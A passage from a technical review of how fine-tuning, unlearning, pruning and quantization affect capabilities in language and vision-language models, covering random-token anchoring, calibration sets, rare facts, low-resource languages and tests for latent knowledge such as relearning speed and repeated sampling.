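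To expose such losses, Kumar and colleagues propose the worst-k curve:

1. For each benchmark, divide the change in score by the original score.
2. Sort these relative changes from worst to best.
3. For each k, average the k worst.

The curve gives the worst loss at k = 1 and the average loss at the largest k. The table shows the published scores of the smallest model after training on routes. The anchors are either curated images with questions or random tokens, the two kinds that Kumar and colleagues compared.

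| Number of worst benchmarks averaged | No anchors | 1,280 curated anchors | 1,280 random anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −40.5% | −14.1% | −3.5% |
| 2 | −26.9% | −11.3% | −2.9% |
| 3 | −21.3% | −6.4% | −2.4% |
| 5 | −13.8% | −1.7% | −1.3% |
| 10 | +0.4% | +11.1% | +10.5% |

Curated anchors do slightly better than random ones on the ordinary average, but their worst loss is four times as large. The runs with anchors used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the run without them, which accounts for part of the improvement. Without anchors, that algorithm's worst loss was 27.9%.

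Reading the model's answers might not reveal the damage. Kumar and colleagues describe a picture of three waterlilies. The original model listed the position of each one and answered three. After training on medical images, the model followed the same step-by-step format but listed a nonexistent fourth flower at the upper right. In a picture of a dining table, the original model checked for hidden chairs before answering, while the trained model stated that all the chairs were visible and gave a wrong count.

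### Anchors made of random tokens

Kumar and colleagues call their method content-free anchoring. It works in four steps.

1. Draw 1,280 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, choosing every token at random from the model's ordinary vocabulary.
2. Run the original model on each sequence once. At every position, record the average embedding of the tokens it predicts.
3. During training, run the current model on a few of these sequences at each step, and penalise the squared distance between its average embeddings and the recorded ones.
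4. Give more weight to positions where the original model hesitated between a few likely tokens, and less to positions where it was nearly certain or had no preference.

The sequences are gibberish, but the original model still makes a definite prediction at every position, and the penalty preserves those predictions. The original model runs only once, so the developer can remove it from GPU memory afterward. The penalty lengthened each training step by 11%, compared with 37% for a conventional KL penalty.

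For comparison, Kumar and colleagues built a curated anchor set from public training data. It covered science and mathematics, general questions about images, checking which objects are present, charts and documents, and counting. Within each category, they started with a random image and repeatedly added the one least similar to those already chosen, as measured with the model's vision encoder. None of the images came from benchmark test data.

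The next table gives the worst loss on any of the ten benchmarks after the smallest model trained on routes.

| Number of anchors | Curated | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 320 | −9.3% | −14.6% |
| 640 | −25.5% | −8.6% |
| 1,280 | −14.1% | −3.5% |
| 2,560 | −13.3% | −3.3% |

Random anchors had a larger worst loss than curated ones at 320 anchors and a smaller one from 640 onwards. Kumar and colleagues describe the benefit of curated anchors as essentially flat beyond 320, but measured by worst loss it varied widely between runs. The comparison at 1,280 anchors is more reliable because they repeated it with three random seeds. The worst loss there was 13.7% with curated anchors and 3.8% with random ones.

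Random anchors also contain more than four times as many tokens as curated ones, which average about 486. With about 650,000 tokens of each, the worst losses were nearly equal, and curated anchors did better over the three worst benchmarks. With about 1.3 million tokens of each, random anchors did better on both measures. A team with room for only a few hundred anchors would therefore have reason to choose them by content.

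Including a skill in the curated set didn't always protect it. A fifth of the curated anchors involved locating and counting objects, yet counting declined the most when the model trained on routes with 1,280 of these anchors.

### Why random tokens worked

The content of the anchors is only part of the explanation. Kumar and colleagues also varied the penalty, using 1,280 anchors and the same routes task. Their scores give these worst losses:

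| Penalty | Curated anchors | Random anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance, weighted by position | −14.1% | −3.5% |
| Embedding distance, unweighted | −16.0% | −11.6% |
| KL divergence, weighted by position | −15.0% | −5.8% |
| KL divergence, unweighted | −15.3% | −14.5% |

With plain KL divergence, random and curated anchors performed about the same. Most of the advantage of random tokens appeared only when the penalty was concentrated on positions where the original model was uncertain, possibly because random text contains many positions where the model's predictions carry little information, and the weighting reduces their influence. These are single runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. But replacing a curated set with random tokens while keeping an ordinary KL penalty would probably not reproduce the main result.

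How the tokens are drawn also matters. In a short test of 100 training steps on medical images, drawing tokens evenly from the whole vocabulary gave a CountBenchQA score of 80.8%, compared with 68.3% without anchors. Drawing only from the 1,000 most common tokens gave 80.2%, but drawing from the 16,000 most common gave 71.3%. A blend of natural word frequencies and even sampling gave 60.7%, lower than using no anchors.

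Kumar and colleagues treat gaps below about 10 points in this test as noise. Even allowing for that noise, the scores don't follow the share of the vocabulary each method covers, and the theory did not predict their order. Kwon and colleagues' self-generated passages, which worked well in knowledge editing, would be a natural addition to this comparison.

### Results across tasks and models

Kumar and colleagues applied the same recipe to every combination of task and model size, choosing the settings only by performance on the new task. The table gives the worst loss on any of the ten benchmarks.

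| New task | Parameters | No added protection | KL penalty | Curated anchors | Random anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes | 2 billion | −40.5% | −33.2% | −14.1% | −3.5% |
| Routes | 4 billion | −1.2% | −6.3% | −0.1% | −0.1% |
| Routes | 8 billion | −15.0% | −14.2% | −12.1% | −3.1% |
| Medical images | 2 billion | −31.4% | −36.0% | −8.2% | −0.3% |
| Medical images | 4 billion | −25.0% | −16.8% | −13.6% | −3.6% |
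| Medical images | 8 billion | −8.1% | −7.6% | −3.5% | −1.8% |
| Puzzles | 2 billion | −24.8% | −28.4% | −20.2% | −9.1% |
| Puzzles | 4 billion | −25.8% | −7.8% | −11.5% | −5.5% |
| Puzzles | 8 billion | −28.5% | −9.6% | −7.1% | −4.4% |

With random anchors, the worst loss ranged from 0.1% to 9.1%. Curated anchors came second, with a worst loss of 20.2%. Among runs that learned the new task well, every method without anchors that Kumar and colleagues ran on all nine combinations lost at least 36% on some benchmark. The KL penalty on the new task's prompts had inconsistent effects, and in three of the nine cases the worst loss was larger with it than without it.

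Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights, had the worst single failure among the reinforcement learning methods. When the 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical images, its score on questions about documents fell from 64.4% to 3.8%. Kumar and colleagues attribute the drop to the method's estimates of each weight's importance, which become outdated as the weights change.

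The recipe also worked on two other families of vision-language models. On medical images, it cut the worst loss from 43% to 5% for InternVL3.5-1B and from 48% to 4% for Gemma 4 E2B. Adding it to supervised fine-tuning of the smallest Qwen3-VL model cut the worst loss from 79% to 9% and lowered accuracy on the new task from 95.1% to 92.5%. These results are strong evidence that a sample with no meaningful content can protect skills that nobody selected, at least in models of this size trained for up to 600 steps.

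### Smaller losses in text-only models

Language models without vision lost much less capability under reinforcement learning. Kumar and colleagues trained four of them, with at most a few billion parameters, on tasks such as multiplication, medical terminology and writing search queries. The largest relative drop on any benchmark was 7.2%, when one model's GSM8K score fell from 46.1% to 42.8%. Random anchors reduced that drop to 1.7%. In another run, a model refused 98.3% of harmful prompts both before and after reinforcement learning on GSM8K.

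These results agree with *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing*. The insurance team may have little ordinary forgetting to prevent if it uses reinforcement learning on a text model, but it should expect considerably more if it uses supervised fine-tuning on a collection of old letters.

However, reinforcement learning can cause severe forgetting, even in very small networks. Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with clothes and digits, but unlike the network in *RL's Razor*, theirs had not already learned to tell odd digits from even ones. Reinforcement learning on that task cut its accuracy on clothes from 88.7% to 16.7%. With anchors, accuracy on clothes was 86.6% using stored pictures of clothes and 86.4% using random inputs.

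A model that can already do part of a task may need less change to master it. *Retaining by Doing* supports this with a simulation in which reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did. Among the models that learned routes, the smallest could solve only 3.5% of them before training and lost the most. But the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models started at 27.6% and 28.7%, and their worst losses without added protection were 1.2% and 15%, respectively. Prior skill therefore doesn't fully explain the losses, and a team could not rely on it to predict whether training will be safe.

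### Protecting one named skill

Unlike random anchors, Zhou and Xie's fine-tuning method, Fora, protects one skill that the developer names. This suits a team that knows which skill it can't lose. For example, if the insurance model must keep answering questions about policy terms, a few hundred such questions could define the directions to protect.

Good retention of the named skill is evidence about that skill and others that share its directions. It is weak evidence about other skills, because the constraint pushes the update into the remaining directions, which those skills may use. Kwon and colleagues saw this effect in knowledge editing, where a constraint built from encyclopedia text steered changes towards mathematics. To test whether Fora protects capabilities in general, researchers would need to name one skill, such as mathematics, and measure several unnamed ones, such as programming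 and translation. They would also need a run without the constraint, since unnamed skills might survive simply because the new task doesn't disturb them.

### Benchmarks as a sample of capabilities

The worst-k curve has a similar limitation because it covers only the benchmarks someone chose to run. Adding a benchmark can increase the worst loss found but never reduce it.

Kumar and colleagues ran six more benchmarks on the smallest models trained on routes. They had not used these benchmarks to choose the anchors or settings. The worst loss rose from 3.5% to 7.4% with random anchors and from 14.1% to 29.9% with curated anchors. It also rose for three of the four methods without anchors.

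The two kinds of anchor failed to preserve different skills. With curated anchors, which included documents but no diagrams, the model kept almost all of its text recognition but lost 6.5% on understanding diagrams. With random anchors, it lost 7.4% on text recognition and nothing on diagrams. The 29.9% loss for the model with curated anchors came from ScreenSpot, which tests whether a model can locate items on a computer screen. This model had begun to reason step by step where the original answered directly, and it ran out of space on 11.5% of the questions. Without ScreenSpot, the two kinds of anchor were about equal on the new benchmarks.

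The calculation behind the rule of three shows roughly how much 16 benchmarks can establish. Even if they were a random draw from all of a model's capabilities and the worst loss among them was 7.4%, up to about 17% of its capabilities could have lost more, at 95% confidence. With ten benchmarks, the figure is 26%.

Researchers build benchmarks for skills that many people care about and that a program can score, so the 16 benchmarks are not a random sample of capabilities, and several of them overlap. A skill that only one prompt in 100,000 requires will probably have no benchmark. Each score is an average over hundreds of questions, which can hide a model's lost ability to answer one unusual kind of question. Accuracy alone also can't show whether a model has stopped producing solutions that were already rare.

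## Experiments in unlearning and compression

Fine-tuning usually harms other skills by accident. Unlearning deliberately makes a model worse at something, and compression alters or deletes weights throughout the network. Both unlearning and compression therefore rely heavily on a small sample to protect the capabilities the model should keep.

### How unlearning divides its loss

Most unlearning methods train on the retain set together with a forget set, the material to remove. They minimise

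forget loss + λ × retain loss

where λ sets how much the retained material counts. The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at the forget set. In gradient ascent, for example, it is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed, so every step makes the unwanted answers less likely. Other methods teach the model to give random answers or to refuse. The retain loss is usually ordinary training on the retain set or a KL penalty.

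The two terms conflict most where the two sets are similar. If the team with the insurance letters has to remove one customer's claim, letters about similar claims are probably most at risk, and a random retain set may contain very few of them.

### Damage close to the deleted examples

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, tested which images a classifier gets worse at after unlearning. They compared each unlearned classifier with one retrained from scratch without the deleted data. The retrained classifier also gets worse at images related to the deleted ones, because it has seen fewer images of that kind, so this comparison counts only the damage that retraining would have avoided.

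In their main experiment, they deleted half the photographs of couches from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The table shows accuracy relative to the retrained network, in percentage points.

| Method | All retained images | Retained couches | All test images | Test couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −1.3 | −33.1 | −2.5 | −18.6 |
| Influence unlearning | −0.3 | −25.0 | −0.6 | −17.6 |
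| Random labels | −5.3 | −11.4 | −4.2 | +0.6 |
| Local teacher | −0.5 | −2.2 | −1.3 | −6.6 |

Influence unlearning, which estimates how the deleted images affected the weights and subtracts that effect, has almost perfect overall scores, but the remaining couches make up only about 0.5% of the retained images, so a 25-point loss on them lowers the overall score by little more than a tenth of a point. Unlearning with random labels did wider damage, and the resulting network matched the retrained one on test couches.

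Dolgova and Stich also sorted the images by how similar their internal representations were to those of the deleted couches. The gap to retraining grew with similarity for both retained and test images. They found the same pattern with other classes, with 90% of a class deleted, and with a different network trained on photographs of house numbers.

A larger retain set does not necessarily solve the problem. Dolgova and Stich prove that, for a simplified classifier, training with random labels on the deleted examples and correct labels on every retained example eventually produces a model that matches a retrained model on all the retained examples. The two may not match on new inputs near the deleted examples.

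Suppose the retained example has features (1, 0) and the deleted one has (1, 1). A retrained classifier with weights (2, 0) gives both a score of 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%. Training on random labels pushes the deleted example's score to 0, or 50%, while the retain loss keeps the retained example's score at 2. A classifier with weights (2, −2) gives these scores. But it also lowers the score of a new input halfway between the two, (1, 0.5), from 2 to 1, and its probability from 88% to 73%. A check on the retain set would miss this drop because the retained example's score hasn't changed.

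Dolgova and Stich therefore replaced the random labels on the deleted examples with the predictions of a small network, the local teacher, trained on the retained images most similar to the deleted ones. This removed most of the damage to retained couches, though accuracy on test couches still fell by 6.6 points. The teacher's training images had to be similar to the deleted ones. When they were chosen at random, the unlearned network recognised only 20% of the deleted couches, compared with 53% when the most similar images were used and 47% after retraining.

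### Neighbouring facts in language models

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, found a similar pattern in a language model. They removed facts about particular people and other entities from Llama3-8B-Instruct, then compared its answers on the retain set with the original model's. The closer a retained example's representation was to the forget set, the more its answer had changed.

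They also scored the model on neighbouring facts it was supposed to keep. In the next table, a lower forget score means more successful forgetting. NPO is an unlearning method that trains the model to avoid the unwanted answers.

| Method | Forget score | Neighbouring facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 | 63.3 |
| NPO | 31.5 | 72.1 | 62.8 |
| NPO with ordinary training on the retain set | 33.9 | 73.4 | 63.2 |
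| NPO with a KL penalty on the retain set | 34.3 | 73.7 | 63.3 |

The KL penalty fully restored the MMLU score but recovered only 1.6 of the 15.5 points lost on neighbouring facts, and the model forgot slightly less of what it was supposed to forget. With gradient ascent, the score on neighbouring facts was 75.5 with the penalty and 79.8 without it. Every method in the comparison scored between 62.7 and 63.6 on MMLU, so a team that checked only MMLU would have concluded that all of them were harmless.

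Xu, Qu and colleagues propose drawing more retain examples from near the forget set. They rank the retain set by distance and give an example of rank r the sampling weight

1 + β × max(0, 1 − r/m)

where m is the number of examples that count as near and β sets how strongly to favour them. Adding this step to their own method, which uses reinforcement learning, raised the score on neighbouring facts from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another. Forgetting hardly changed. The ranking also stayed nearly constant during training, so a team can compute it once at the start.

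The gain is useful but recovers only about a quarter of the loss, since the original model scored 87.6. Some of the remaining loss may be unavoidable with any deletion method, but the scores can't show how much without a retrained language model for comparison. They also don't show whether the forgotten facts are still somewhere in the weights.

### Compression as a constraint on layer outputs

Compression has no forget set, but several common methods still try to freeze responses on a sample. GPTQ, a widely used quantization method, handles one layer at a time. As Monaco, Cunegatti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frequency Matters*, it looks for new weights Ŵ that minimise

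‖WX − ŴX‖²

where the columns of X are the activations that enter the layer when the model processes the calibration set. SparseGPT, a pruning method, has the same aim but must set a chosen share of the weights to zero.

If Δ is the change in the weights, the error is ‖ΔX‖², which is the soft penalty from knowledge editing with X in place of K₀. An editor can make this penalty zero by changing nothing, but a compressor has to round or delete weights, so it can only choose which inputs the change affects. Both compression methods process the weights in sequence, and after changing some, they adjust those not yet processed so that the errors cancel on the calibration activations.

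If a row of the matrix is (0.4, 0.4) and its two inputs are always equal in the calibration text, SparseGPT can delete the first weight and double the second, giving (0, 0.8). A method that deletes the first weight without adjusting the second leaves (0, 0.4).

| Input | Original output | Delete and adjust | Delete only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), as in the calibration text | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| (1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
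| (0, 1) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The adjustment exactly preserves the response to the calibration text, but it doubles the output for another input, which deletion alone would not have changed. Adjusting weights can therefore preserve more than deletion alone when the calibration set is good, but it can also do more damage when the set is narrow.

Two other popular methods use the sample in a more limited way. Wanda multiplies each weight's size by the overall size of its input on the calibration set, deletes the weights with the lowest products and leaves the rest unchanged. AWQ finds the inputs with the largest activations and scales up their weights before rounding, so that those weights lose less precision.

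### Averages that hid the calibration source

Earlier research found that the choice of calibration text made only a modest difference to average scores. Xu and colleagues, whose pruned Llama model lost nearly all its coding ability, argue that averaging hid larger differences. They compared 15 sources of calibration text, using the usual 128 sequences from each. When they removed 60% of the weights with SparseGPT, average accuracy on two common-sense benchmarks varied by only 2.85 points across four calibration sets, but the share of coding ability that survived ranged from 0.4% to 52.3%.

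The common-sense average included no coding test, but even a broad average can hide differences, as it did in fine-tuning. With Wanda, the overall scores for four sources were within 0.92 points of one another, but their general ability scores varied by about 7 points, as did their code scores.

In these experiments, calibration sources that preserved general ability tended to preserve mathematics and code poorly. Calibrating SparseGPT on MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems, preserved 52.2% of the model's mathematical ability, compared with 14.5% for the web text C4, but general ability fell from 60.7% to 46.2%. Looking for a cause, Xu and colleagues found that text harder for the model to predict was associated with better general ability and worse mathematics and code. They call this exploratory because it was not statistically significant after correcting for the 48 relationships they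 tested. The only relationship that remained significant was that repetitive calibration text preserved general ability poorly when they pruned with Wanda.

The best real calibration set was an equal mixture of general text, common-sense questions, code and mathematics, still only 128 sequences in total. The table gives the average share of ability the model kept after SparseGPT across these four areas.

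| Calibration text | 30% of weights removed | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 93.3 | 81.7 | 62.1 | 40.0 |
| MetaMath | 97.8 | 90.3 | 75.1 | 50.0 |
| Equal mixture | 97.9 | 91.3 | 79.3 | 58.8 |

At 30%, a team could use almost any of these sources. At 60%, the choice mattered a great deal, and even the best mixture preserved only 37.8% of mathematical ability. That mixture also did best on a second set of benchmarks, scoring 64.4 compared with 44.4 for C4. But those benchmarks tested the same four areas, so they provide little evidence about abilities in other areas.

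Even a poorly matched sample was much better than none. Deleting the smallest weights, without any calibration text, left an average of 9.5% of the model's ability, compared with 40.0% for SparseGPT with C4. Some of that difference comes from the algorithm, but the benefit extended beyond the sample's main content to mathematics, where the model kept 14.5% of its ability with C4 and 1.9% with no sample. Coding did not benefit, with 0.4% kept with C4 and 1.2% with no sample.

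Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution*, found that sentiment classification is another skill general benchmarks can miss. When they pruned an older OPT model with Wanda, its accuracy at classifying Yelp reviews as positive or negative was 77.4% with one calibration set and 55.1% with another, not far above chance. In a pruned Llama model, they found a neuron whose response to the word "badly" had fallen by 96%. This fits their explanation that pruning removes the neurons that detect sentiment, but it doesn't show that this neuron caused the lower accuracy.

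### Calibration for reasoning

Calibrating on mathematics may protect mathematical ability better than calibrating on web text. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) used a calibration set with equal numbers of problems from GSM8K, the harder MATH collection, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. This set worked well for pruning. When SparseGPT removed half of Llama-3.1-8B's weights, calibrating on it raised the GSM8K score from 36.9 to 55.0 and the MMLU score from 48.3 to 56.9, while HellaSwag fell by less than a point.

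The same set did serious damage when they used AWQ to quantize Qwen-2.5-7B to 4 bits.

| Benchmark | Default calibration | Reasoning calibration |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.55 | 54.67 |
| ARC-Challenge | 54.35 | 42.49 |
| MMLU | 70.75 | 67.95 |
| GSM8K | 86.58 | 84.53 |
| MATH-500 | 72.20 | 73.80 |

(The text of the paper gives the lower HellaSwag score as 54.57.) The model lost about 25 points on HellaSwag and gained almost nothing in mathematics, where ordinary quantization had done little harm. The ARC-Challenge score fell by 12 points even though the calibration set contained ARC-Challenge questions. Including a skill in a probe set therefore does not guarantee that the skill will be preserved, as Kumar and colleagues also found for counting during fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same change lowered the HellaSwag score by less than 7 points and raised the GSM8K score by almost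 5.

He and colleagues found a more regular trade-off when they quantized Llama-3-8B to 4 bits with GPTQ.

| Calibration text | Common sense | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | 65.2 | 31.2 | 34.8 |
| Common-sense questions | 68.8 | 28.4 | 31.4 |
| Mathematics questions | 63.2 | 36.9 | 32.2 |
| Code questions | 62.8 | 29.8 | 39.3 |

Each specialised set improved the skill it targeted and reduced the other two. Adding more text from one source did not make up for choosing it poorly. Most skills improved little beyond 64 to 128 samples, and Qwen2.5-7B's coding score with GPTQ fell from 57.7% with 16 samples to 34.0% with 128.

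### Evidence that the source hardly matters

Paglieri, Dash and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs*. They quantized six models to 4 or 8 bits with different calibration sets, including ordinary web text, random punctuation, benchmark questions and translations of the same sentences into many languages. The older model OPT 6.7B did much worse when calibrated on random punctuation and, at 4 bits, on most languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. Newer models, including Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, scored about the same with every set.

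They attribute the difference to outliers, a few activations that are far larger than the rest. A quantizer has to cover these values or protect the weights they pass through. In OPT, different texts produce different patterns of outliers. In the newer models, the outliers appear in the same positions regardless of the text, so even punctuation is enough to locate them. *DuQuant* (2024) likewise found that the choice of calibration data had a relatively minor effect on LLaMA2-7B.

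Like Kumar and colleagues' success with random tokens, these findings are encouraging for small probe sets. But Paglieri and colleagues measured perplexity on English Wikipedia text and accuracy on three English benchmarks of science and common sense. Another group, He and colleagues, quantized a version of the same Llama-3 model to 4 bits with GPTQ and tested it on mathematics and code. The mathematics score was 16.7% with Japanese calibration text and 31.2% with English. The two results are compatible if quantization leaves enough precision for common multiple-choice questions but not for long calculations, where one wrong step makes the answer wrong.

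The effect of calibration text also depends on how much compression changes the model. At 8 bits, Paglieri and colleagues found that even OPT was insensitive to the calibration language. When Monaco and colleagues used Wanda to remove only 25% of Llama-3.1-8B's weights, average accuracy over eleven tasks stayed between 62.3% and 63.1% for every kind of text they used, compared with 63.4% before pruning. GSM8K scores varied by only 2.5 points. Xu and colleagues' results at 30% support the same conclusion.

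The algorithm also matters, as the example with two weights suggests. At 60% sparsity on Llama, the gap between C4 and the equal mixture was 18.8 points with SparseGPT but only 3.8 with Wanda. A small generic sample is therefore probably enough for common skills when a team makes a mild change to a recent model with a method that doesn't adjust the surviving weights. It is still worth testing the result, because the HellaSwag loss with AWQ was large even though AWQ uses its sample only to choose scaling factors and 4 bits is a routine setting.

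### Rare facts

Researchers noticed uneven damage from compression well before they applied it to large language models. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues pruned image classifiers and found that overall accuracy barely changed, while accuracy on a small subset of images fell disproportionately. These images were often unusual or noisy, or showed something rare in the training data.

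PopQA allows a comparable test of language models because it records how many people view the Wikipedia page of each question's subject. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) studied models that keep part of their knowledge in large lookup tables. Reading a DeepSeek model's table at 1 bit per number lowered accuracy by 6.24 points on the quarter of questions with the most obscure subjects and by 1.51 points on the quarter with the most popular subjects.

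*N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) describes a compression method that lowered average accuracy by only 0.07 points across 40 tasks on a DeepSeek model. On a Qwen model, however, the errors it introduced on PopQA were significantly more common for less popular subjects.

However, *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) found that, under many kinds of pruning and quantization, models usually kept a larger share of their original PopQA accuracy on rare facts than on popular ones. The pattern was weaker on a second dataset. The choice of measure explains some of the disagreement. If accuracy falls from 60% to 42% on popular subjects and from 10% to 8% on obscure ones, it has fallen more on popular subjects in both points and proportion, but the model still answers far fewer questions correctly about obscure subjects.

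It can't easily explain the result for lookup tables, though. There, accuracy fell by four times as many points on obscure subjects as on popular ones, so the proportional loss could have been smaller on obscure subjects only if the original model had been more than four times as accurate on them. A likelier explanation is that these models rely on their tables most for obscure facts, whereas pruning affects the whole network.

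A better calibration set may not preserve rare facts. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) rounded activations to 4 bits and found that models first lost the facts that few other models had learned. Different quantizers tended to remove the same facts from a given model, and random noise of equal strength removed more knowledge than the rounding error did. This suggests that models store rare facts weakly, so almost any disturbance can erase them. A probe set could help, but only by reducing the disturbance in the directions those facts use.

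Monaco and colleagues offer one way to look for those directions. Their method builds a sample by repeatedly picking the text that adds the most new vocabulary, because random samples contain too few rare words. It beat random sampling in 24 of 33 comparisons, with average gains of 0.6 to 0.9 points. Those comparisons used common benchmarks. PopQA would test more directly whether rare words in the sample protect rare facts.

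### Low-resource languages

Languages with little training text are a larger and more visible part of the long tail. In *Calibrating Beyond English*, Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026) quantized Llama3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to 4 bits with calibration sets of equal size in different languages. They measured perplexity in ten languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa. Multilingual mixtures gave the lowest average perplexity, up to 3.52 points lower than English alone. GPTQ was more sensitive than AWQ to the choice of calibration languages. With AWQ, the average perplexity on Llama fell only from 14.88 to 14.64.

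With AWQ on Llama, calibrating on isiXhosa also improved predictions in Sotho and Zulu, two related languages outside the sample. This is expected from the algebra if related languages share directions.

The effect on accuracy is less certain. For Llama quantized with GPTQ, the score on a multilingual version of MMLU was 48.9% with English calibration and 50.5% with a mixture of 112 languages, a difference about as large as its statistical error. Calibrating only on Swahili lowered the score to 44.3%, a larger change than the gain from the mixture.

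von Rad and colleagues show why an English test is not enough. GPTQ left Llama-3.1-8B's score on English MMLU almost unchanged, at 61.4%, but reduced its average on a multilingual version from 56.0% to 49.3%. They found no consistent extra loss for low-resource languages, a group in which they include Bengali, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Yoruba. With GPTQ, these languages kept 92% of their original score and high-resource languages kept 87%.

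Those percentages understate the damage from pruning, because random guessing on four-choice questions earns 25%. When Wanda removed half of Llama's weights, the model kept 67% of its score in low-resource languages and 75% in high-resource ones. Of its points above chance, it kept 30% in low-resource languages and 57% in high-resource ones. In Yoruba, its score fell from 35.3% to 22.8%, no better than guessing.

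## Tests for knowledge that a model does not normally show

A model that scores at chance in Yoruba after pruning may still have some knowledge of Yoruba in its weights. A model can also lose knowledge that it wasn't showing while its scores stay the same.

Output checks are weakest here because two models can respond identically to every possible input and still differ in how quickly they would learn something new. For example, two tiny networks might each multiply their input by a weight a and then by a weight b. Both have a = 0, so both output 0 for every input, but b is 10 in the first network and 0.1 in the second. Each is then trained to output 1 for an input of 1, using one step of gradient descent on half the squared error with a learning rate of 0.01. The step adds 0.01 × b to a and leaves b unchanged. The first network now outputs 0.1 × 10 = 1, the target, while the second outputs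 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001, a difference that no comparison of their outputs before training could have predicted.

Researchers look for such hidden differences by training the models further, sampling many answers to the same question, or comparing activations.

### Speed of relearning

In a relearning test, researchers fine-tune a model on examples of a missing skill and record how quickly the skill returns. The test needs a control because any capable model learns something from new examples. The best control is a model that never had the skill, which researchers call an oracle.

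In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used this test to check whether copying an oracle's outputs removes a skill. They trained small models from scratch, so they knew what each one had learned.

| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 100 million parameters | 300 million parameters |
| Skill to keep | English | Addition and subtraction |
| Skill to remove | Korean | Multiplication and division |
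| Original model's training data | 1 billion tokens of each language | All four operations and English text |
| Oracle's training data | 1 billion tokens of English | Addition, subtraction and English text |
| Data for relearning | About 8 million tokens | About 2 million tokens |

One experiment trained two networks, the original model and one that started from random weights, to match the oracle's outputs on text covering both skills until the KL divergence was close to zero. It then fine-tuned both networks and the oracle on the removed skill for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates, and compared the fastest relearning for each of the three.

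Before relearning, the two copies and the oracle behaved almost identically. The copy that started as the original model then relearned the skill much faster than the oracle did, in both settings. The copy that started from random weights relearned it at about the oracle's speed.

Ordinary unlearning gave similar results. One method, which trains the model to make uninformative predictions on the forget set, cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1.3%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 87.5% to 80%. A little fine-tuning restored the removed skill. When Lee and colleagues trained a fresh network to copy the unlearned model's outputs, that network relearned the skill much more slowly. Copying helped less after RMU, which had left the arithmetic model with 62% accuracy on the skill to keep and 6.8% on the skill to remove.

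### What the starting weights contribute

These experiments show that matching outputs need not transfer latent knowledge from one model to another, but they don't show that a lightly modified model loses its latent knowledge. The fresh network started from random weights, so it had no knowledge of Korean to lose. A model that has gone through a few edits or a short fine-tuning run starts with nearly all of the original's weights, as the fast-relearning copy did. It may keep many latent skills because its weights have changed so little, in which case the probe set does little to preserve them.

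How much of a skill the fresh network learns also depends on the teacher. The unlearned models gave uninformative predictions on Korean text, and the fresh network was trained to copy them. A teacher that still has a skill but rarely uses it might pass on more of it.

Lee and colleagues also tested starting points between the original weights and random ones. They shrank all the weights of an unlearned model by a chosen fraction and added noise. They then trained the damaged network to copy the unlearned model's outputs until it recovered at least 95% of that model's performance on the skill to keep, or had gone through the training data once. The more they damaged the weights, the more slowly the removed skill came back. For Korean, a fraction of 0.2 already made a noticeable difference, while arithmetic required about 0.55.

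A developer who prunes a model heavily and then trains it to restore its old outputs does something similar. Based on this evidence, the outputs could recover while latent skills remain lost.

The method was less successful on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, from which Lee and colleagues removed hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking. The knowledge returned more slowly, but the MMLU score fell by an average of 4.88%. They suspect the repair was too short, since it used text amounting to only 0.015% of the model's original training data.

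Relearning speed also depends on the training settings. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses relearning speed to score image classifiers and finds that the score varies with the learning rate. A team should therefore try several learning rates before concluding that a skill is gone.

### Many answers to one question

Repeated sampling can reveal knowledge without further training. If 2% of a model's answers contain a fact, there is a 73% chance that at least one of 64 answers will include it.

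Unlearning tests usually have the model choose its most likely token at every step, which produces the same answer each time. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) instead sampled many answers and scored the most revealing one. On three unlearning benchmarks, this score rose sharply with the number of samples for almost every existing method they tested.

In one example, the question was which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. Three unlearned models gave irrelevant text as their most likely answer, but each produced the correct number, 669, at least once in 64 samples. A control model retrained without the text the others were meant to forget also did so. The number is easy to guess, so a correct answer among many samples is weak evidence of stored knowledge unless the control model answers correctly less often.

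Reisizadeh and colleagues developed an unlearning method that repeatedly adds the model's own leaked answers to the forget set. On one benchmark, it reduced leakage to almost zero, even with 128 samples. But Lee and colleagues' results suggest that such a model should also be tested for relearning before anyone concludes that the knowledge is gone.

### Solutions that disappear during reinforcement learning

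Teams that want to preserve a model's abilities worry that it will stop giving correct answers that were already rare. Researchers measure this loss with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Average accuracy can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving one problem from 30% to 90% and lowers its chance on another from 5% to 0.5%. Average accuracy on the first attempt rises from 17.5% to about 45%. But the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts falls from 98% to 64%, because the model is now much less likely to solve the second problem even once.

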